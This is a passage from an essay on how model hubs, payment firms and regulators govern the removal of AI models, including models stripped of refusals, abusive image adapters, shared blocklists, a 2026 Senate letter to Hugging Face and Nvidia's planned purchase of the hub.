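The DSA requires hosts above the small-company limit to report their moderation at least once a year, sorted by type of violation and restriction. These reports may not show how often hubs remove models, because a removed adapter and a removed comment can fall under the same violation. The EU database of statements of reasons has labels for text, images, video, apps and synthetic media, but none for AI models, so researchers cannot simply filter for model removals.

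No major hub appears to have published how many models it has removed, under which rules, and how many it restored on appeal. The best figures still come from outsiders, such as the researchers' count of models that Civitai deleted. Figures on appeals would be especially useful because they would show how often hubs admit that they removed a model by mistake.

### Why licence terms are hard to enforce

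Heron's licence forbids harassment and malware, but its developer may have trouble finding a legal claim against Night Heron users who ignore it. Copyright protects human authorship, and an automated training process sets a model's weights. Courts have not settled whether anyone owns a copyright in those weights. Without one, the licence may be only a contract, which binds just the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Night Heron from a page that omits the licence may never have agreed.

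Even a valid copyright might not help against misuse. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. Another court limited this in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), holding that players who used bots in an online game broke its terms but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on bots did not concern copying or any other right that copyright protects. A licence's ban on harassment looks similar, since a blackmailer's message does not copy Heron. A requirement that derivatives carry the same licence is easier to enforce because it concerns distribution.

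A developer that sues for breach of contract can normally recover only its own losses, and the developer of a free model loses little when a stranger uses it to threaten an ex-partner. The victim is not a party to the licence, so they generally cannot sue under it. The developer would also have to identify an uploader who may be using a false name in another country, and it could not see a breach on a private computer.

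A developer can send hosts copyright notices to try to get its weights removed without going to court, as Meta did in 2023 after the weights of its first Llama model leaked. Hosts often comply because this preserves their protection under the DMCA, and they can do so without deciding whether weights are copyrightable. After Cox, a host that ignores a notice is less likely to be liable for its customer's infringement, so developers have also lost some of this leverage over hosts.

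## Arguments over legitimacy and private power

US law lets a hub delete almost any model, and EU law mostly regulates how the hub does it, but neither settles whether a company should use that power. Legal scholars had argued about this for years before anyone uploaded a model with its refusal behavior removed, because web hosts, payment firms and social networks have similar power over websites and posts.

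### Governments, companies and the people they restrict

In the twentieth century, governments that wanted to suppress speech usually targeted the speaker with fines, lawsuits or prison. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), the Yale constitutional scholar Jack Balkin contrasts this approach with newer methods that target the companies speakers depend on, such as search engines and payment systems. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), he adds that these companies also govern speakers through their terms of service and software.

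One of Balkin's main worries is collateral censorship, in which a government threatens one party to control what another says. Unlike a newspaper defending its own reporters, a host has little reason to defend a stranger's upload. Suppose a hobbyist's model is worth $1 a year to a hub, and the fine for hosting an illegal model is $100,000. A hub that considered only money would delete the model if the chance that it was illegal exceeded 1 in 100,000, so it would delete even a model that was 99.99% likely to be legal.

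Balkin compares the result to the old licensing of printing presses. The uploader has to wait for the company's permission, although no judge has found the model illegal.

In Balkin's scheme, a company's duties depend on the service it provides. Web hosts and security companies should ignore the content and viewpoint of what they carry. Payment firms should serve every lawful business, so by that standard the firms that pressed Civitai over legal models were wrong. Social networks and search engines have to judge content because they choose what to show people, but they should not judge it arbitrarily.

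Balkin also disagrees with Prince and Starzak of Cloudflare, who accept that hosts have a duty to restrict harmful material. A model hub is hard to place in Balkin's scheme, since it stores files like a web host but also ranks and labels them like a search engine. The search engine's duties seem the better fit, because a hub that already decides which models to promote can hardly claim to treat them all alike.

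Joan Donovan, who studies online extremism, was more willing to see companies act. Her essay, which the Berkman Klein Center presented as *Navigating the Tech Stack* (2019), sorts internet services into levels, from individual websites down through cloud hosts and domain registrars to internet providers and governments. Writing after the El Paso shooting, she concluded that only companies could at that point dismantle the infrastructure of white supremacist sites. Until a global strategy existed, she wanted them to follow the strictest national hate-speech law, such as Germany's.

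Balkin sees that as a danger, because each country could then impose its own limits on the whole world. With models, the risk depends on the subject of the law. Hardly anyone would lose a lawful use if every hub followed the strictest law on child abuse images, but if they all followed the strictest law on political satire, the models of Xi Jinping singing would disappear everywhere.

Some company rules that look voluntary begin with government pressure. In *Chokepoints*, Tusikov examines eight agreements from 2010 to 2013 in which companies such as Google and PayPal promised to act against websites selling counterfeit goods. Tusikov calls the word "voluntary" a "deliberate misnomer" because officials and trademark owners had pressed the companies to sign. In a review of the book, Bannerman (2019) recounts that payment firms were reluctant until the City of London Police threatened them with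 money-laundering charges. Protesters helped defeat a US bill with similar aims in January 2012, but Tusikov shows that private agreements put much of it into effect anyway.

Bannerman's review also traces how the same method spread to less serious offences. Britain began working with payment firms against child abuse sites in 1996. Payment firms agreed to refuse illegal tobacco sellers in 2005, and by 2009 Britain had a similar agreement on counterfeit goods.

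### The case for enforcement

Almost nobody would defend a model trained to make sexual images of a classmate. Its purpose is to harm someone who never consented, and a company that distributes it helps users cause that harm. Opponents of enforcement can accept this and still worry about what companies will ban next, since payment agreements spread from child abuse to counterfeit handbags. The worst cases justify narrow rules against them, but not a general power to decide which models are acceptable.

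Cloud providers, model hubs and app stores are often the only ones who can act in time. The developer of the original model cannot recall it, the uploader may be anonymous and abroad, and the victim may not know that the model exists. Balkin similarly explains that governments turn to infrastructure companies because they are easier to find than speakers and want to keep doing business in the country. But this makes them equally useful to a government that wants to silence its critics. A company's ability to block a model also does not give it the authority to judge that model. Defenders of enforcement can answer that a hub also makes a choice when it leaves a reported model online.

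A third argument is that companies share responsibility for what they host. A researcher on AI Forensics' audit argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse Hugging Face from responsibility for the "predictable outcomes". Senator Margaret Hassan quoted the remark in a letter on the letterhead of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). EFF compares infrastructure companies to landlords, since a libel victim may sue the publisher but not the publisher's landlord. The comparison fits a provider that rents out processors and cannot see what customers do with them, but a hub that runs an undressing tool on its own machines is more like the publisher's printer than its landlord.

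Even a ban that people can get around adds effort, and many casual misusers will give up. The people most likely to give up are those who want the model least, and they may include crime writers as well as blackmailers. The argument is therefore stronger for blocking fake nudes, which have few legitimate uses, than for deleting general language models.

### The case against it

Nobody elected the people who write a hub's rules. EFF complains that decisions at internet chokepoints "have not and will not be made democratically" and wants infrastructure companies to leave such choices to users. The usual reply is that a company may choose what to carry, as a bookshop does, and that the US Constitution protects its choice. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, answers that companies will often use this protection against their users' interests. Balkin (2025), discussing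 *Moody v. NetChoice*, treats infrastructure owners as both speakers and governors of other people's speech. The bookshop comparison is weaker if most people look for models on a single hub, because a customer who dislikes one bookshop can go to another.

The same company also writes the rule, decides whether somebody has broken it and carries out the penalty. Balkin describes such a company as "prosecutor, judge, jury, and executioner". Yet courts could not hear every dispute about 3 million models, and Balkin does not want judges to apply the First Amendment to private companies as if they were governments. He prefers more competition and fairer procedures. The EU's appeal rights are a step towards fairer procedures.

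Hubs will inevitably make mistakes, and they lose little by leaving them uncorrected. Defenders can point out that a wrongly deleted model is usually easy to restore because its maker still has the file, whereas nobody can retrieve every copy of a fake nude that has spread through a school. This is a good reason to block a suspected model first and hear the objection afterwards. But restoring the file may not repair the reputation of someone the hub has wrongly accused of making child abuse material.

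Removal can also destroy useful work. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, note that open models let outsiders check for bias and harmful features, and let developers adapt models to needs that large companies neglect. Access also matters to countries that cannot train their own models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries offer GPUs.

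Most of these uses, like Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its own systems, need capable open-weight models but don't require their refusals to be removed. Novelists, security testers and researchers who study refusals do lose something when they can't get versions without refusals, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many of them use these versions.

### What model creators say about hub rules

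Some of the people hubs regulate support strict rules. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans who make image models, mostly as a hobby, and showed them guidelines based on Civitai's. All 19 recognised that models for making child abuse images or realistic depictions of identifiable people could cause further harm once public. Twelve wanted hubs to ban models capable of serious harm, and participants thought strict rules would ultimately attract more users. One woman had found harmful models while combining other people's work, and worried that her own models might produce something similar.

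The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they could not guarantee that their own models were safe. Each had built on somebody else's model and could not see how people used the result. One creator in the study had found pornographic images that people had made with his model against his wishes. Another, who made football memes, thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him.

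Many complaints were about how hubs write and change their rules. Creators found the wording vague and wanted examples of acceptable training images. Four creators asked hubs to explain rule changes openly and considerately, because frequent ones left them unsure how to update existing models. Kang and colleagues suggest that creators may move to another site if a hub changes its rules abruptly.

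Creators' own communities are unlikely to substitute for a hub's rules. Many of the participants worked in private Discord groups, some of which expelled members for copying another member's model. But the groups did not strictly enforce bans on harmful models unless the harm affected a member. There is also little public discussion on the hub. Of the 1.12 million Hugging Face models that Choksi and colleagues examined, only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes.

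The interviews cannot show what most creators think. The sample was small, entirely American and limited to image models, and people who make abusive models are unlikely to volunteer. In the pilot interviews, participants seemed to give socially acceptable answers about responsibility, so the researchers changed how they raised the subject.

### Seven tests for a removal

These arguments suggest seven tests for a company's decision to restrict a model:

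1. **Source of the rule.** A law from an accountable legislature gives a company more authority than its own terms do. An official's private request gives it none.
2. **Severity.** The company should consider how serious the harm is, whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it.
3. **Precision.** A good measure stops the harmful use and leaves lawful uses alone.
4. **Available alternatives.** The company should first consider whether a milder step would work, or whether a company closer to the harm could act.
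5. **Notice and reasons.** The uploader should learn what the company did, under which rule and on what evidence.
6. **Independent review.** Someone outside the team that made the decision should be able to reverse it.
7. **Public reporting.** The company should publish how many models it restricts, under which rules, at whose request, and how many it restores.

Civil-society groups have written two largely overlapping sets of principles for online services, the Manila Principles of 2015 and the Santa Clara Principles of 2018.

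The tests serve different purposes, so adding up passes and failures would be a mistake. The first three help a company decide whether to act, and the fourth helps it decide how far to go. Notice, review and reporting let other people check the decision, so a company should provide them even when it is confident in its decision.

The table applies the tests to two invented models on a hub. The first is an adapter that its maker built to generate child abuse images. The second is Night Heron, the crime writer's general language model with its refusals removed.

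| Test | Model built to make child abuse images | Night Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Laws against abuse images and, in Britain, a new offence for the tool itself; hub rules too | Probably no law against the model; perhaps a vague hub rule |
| Severity | Extreme, and often irreversible for a real child | Ranges from none, for a novel, to serious, for threats or fraud |
| Precision | Deletion costs almost no lawful use | Deletion stops the novelist along with the blackmailer |
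| Available alternatives | A label or gate would still let people obtain it | Label, gate, filters on hosted inference, action against abusive accounts |
| Notice and reasons | After the hub blocks the file; later if police need time | When the restriction starts, with the exact rule |
| Independent review | By people with legal authority to examine such material | By an outside body that can consider the model's lawful uses |
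| Public reporting | Totals, without names that would help people find copies | Totals by rule, with appeals and restorations |
| **Verdict** | Block at once, report to the authorities and delete | Keep available, with a label or gate if the hub can justify one |

The verdicts differ mainly because every use the adapter's maker intended is abusive, so the hub can judge that file, unlike Night Heron, without knowing who will download it. Legislatures have also already outlawed making child abuse images, so a hub that deletes the adapter is applying their standard rather than its own. If it deleted Night Heron simply for lacking refusals, it would be banning something that legislators have mostly left legal.

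Different facts could change either verdict. If Night Heron's maker advertised it for harassing former partners, deletion would be easier to justify, because the hub would have evidence of a harmful purpose. If Heron could build serious cyberattacks and had strong safeguards, the hub might limit Night Heron to security professionals whose identity it had checked, under a rule it had published in advance.

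The verdict on the adapter assumes that the hub knows what the adapter is. If the only evidence is an experimental test of its weights, the hub should stop downloads and have an authorised organisation check the adapter before accusing anyone.

The tests also produce different results for different companies. A payment firm that cut off a whole hub over one abusive adapter would fail the tests of precision and alternatives, because the hub itself could delete the adapter. The firm would have a much better case if the hub had received a report and refused to act.

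### When shared blocklists become collective exclusion

Because people copy models from hub to hub, Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share information about threats and coordinate their governance. A shared list of file hashes would let one hub recognise exact copies of files that another had removed, but it would also spread mistaken removals from one hub to others.

Suppose someone uploads the same model to three hubs, and each hub's check misses 20% of harmful models and wrongly removes 1% of harmless ones. If the hubs decide separately and their errors are independent, a harmful model stays up on at least one hub 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The chance that all three wrongly remove a harmless model is one in a million (0.01³).

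If each hub instead deletes whatever any of the three has listed, the harmful model stays up only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but a harmless model disappears from all three about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³). In practice, hubs might use the same detection software and make the same mistakes, so separate decisions would protect uploaders less than this calculation suggests.

EFF argues that the risks are different when several companies together take a speaker offline than when one company refuses service. A blocklist shared by model hubs can have that effect even if each hub joins it for good reasons. It becomes collective exclusion when every participating hub treats a listing as final and the uploader has no one who can correct it. Listing people instead of files makes this worse, because a banned person loses unrelated models on every hub that uses the list.

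The hubs' rules also differ. Of the seven hubs whose policies Wang and colleagues compared, all restrict deepfakes of real people, but only three restrict sexualised poses and one restricts models that give health or medical information. If the hubs pooled all their bans, each would enforce the strictest rule that any of them had, so a German hub could have to delete political models that only a Chinese hub forbids.

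The agreements that Tusikov studied are a precedent. Advertising companies used industry-compiled blacklists of sites accused of selling counterfeits, and a listed site could no longer earn money from those companies' advertisements. Tusikov wanted more openness about how companies make such agreements, what they cover and how they work. Such agreements are now common in other areas. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) describes a growing number of voluntary, non-binding arrangements for policing online content.

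A shared list is easiest to defend for child abuse models, since the harm is extreme and the rule hardly varies. An authorised organisation could verify each entry, so that hubs would not have to rely on one another's guesses. For a model such as Night Heron, a hub could tell the others that it had removed the model and why, and each could then decide under its own rules. Either way, somebody has to be able to correct the list and notify every participating hub.

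### The July 2026 Senate letter

Hassan wrote to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, on 30 July 2026, two days after WIRED reported on the AI Forensics audit. She leads the minority-party members of the Joint Economic Committee as its ranking member, and she signed the letter alone. She asked how Hugging Face reviewed image-editing Spaces before they went public, how many it had found capable of making non-consensual intimate imagery, and how many it had removed. Hugging Face had reportedly said it could not filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried, and what technical limits had prevented it.

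Hassan asked for answers by 20 August but cited no legal order and mentioned no penalty, so a court would be unlikely to call this coercion. Her letter also concerned content that the company's rules already banned. Because the letter was public, developers and users could see what she wanted and object to it, which they could not have done with a private request.

Still, Hassan's questions could encourage Hugging Face to remove too much. She asked how many tools the company had removed, but not how many it had removed by mistake or how a developer could appeal. A company that wanted to please her would have an incentive to report many removals. She could have reduced that incentive by also asking for the number of appeals and restorations.

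### Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026) writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site. Nvidia expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that people could choose their own chips, cloud providers and software. This addresses the fear that Nvidia would use the hub to sell its chips. But Nvidia is the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models, so it would write and enforce rules for its competitors' models.

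Nvidia's commercial interest probably favours leaving models online. It sells the processors that run them, and a popular model modified to stop refusing requests can increase demand for chips as much as any other. Nvidia would therefore be more likely to enforce too little than to delete rivals' models. It could also afford far more reviewers than Hugging Face could alone.

The US Justice Department is reportedly asking whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). These questions are about competition, which also affects how much a moderation decision to remove a model matters. Balkin argues that if people expect social networks to enforce standards of behaviour, there should be many networks with different standards. The same argument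 applies to model hubs, because an uploader removed from one of several large hubs can still reach an audience on the others.

Concentration also makes a company a more useful target for officials. Nvidia needs export licences to sell some of its chips abroad, and for now it needs the government not to block this purchase. An official who wanted a model removed would have much more leverage over Nvidia than Hassan had over Hugging Face, and might not need to threaten it explicitly. Rules on notice, appeals and the disclosure of official requests would help outsiders detect such pressure, but Huang did not mention them in his announcement.
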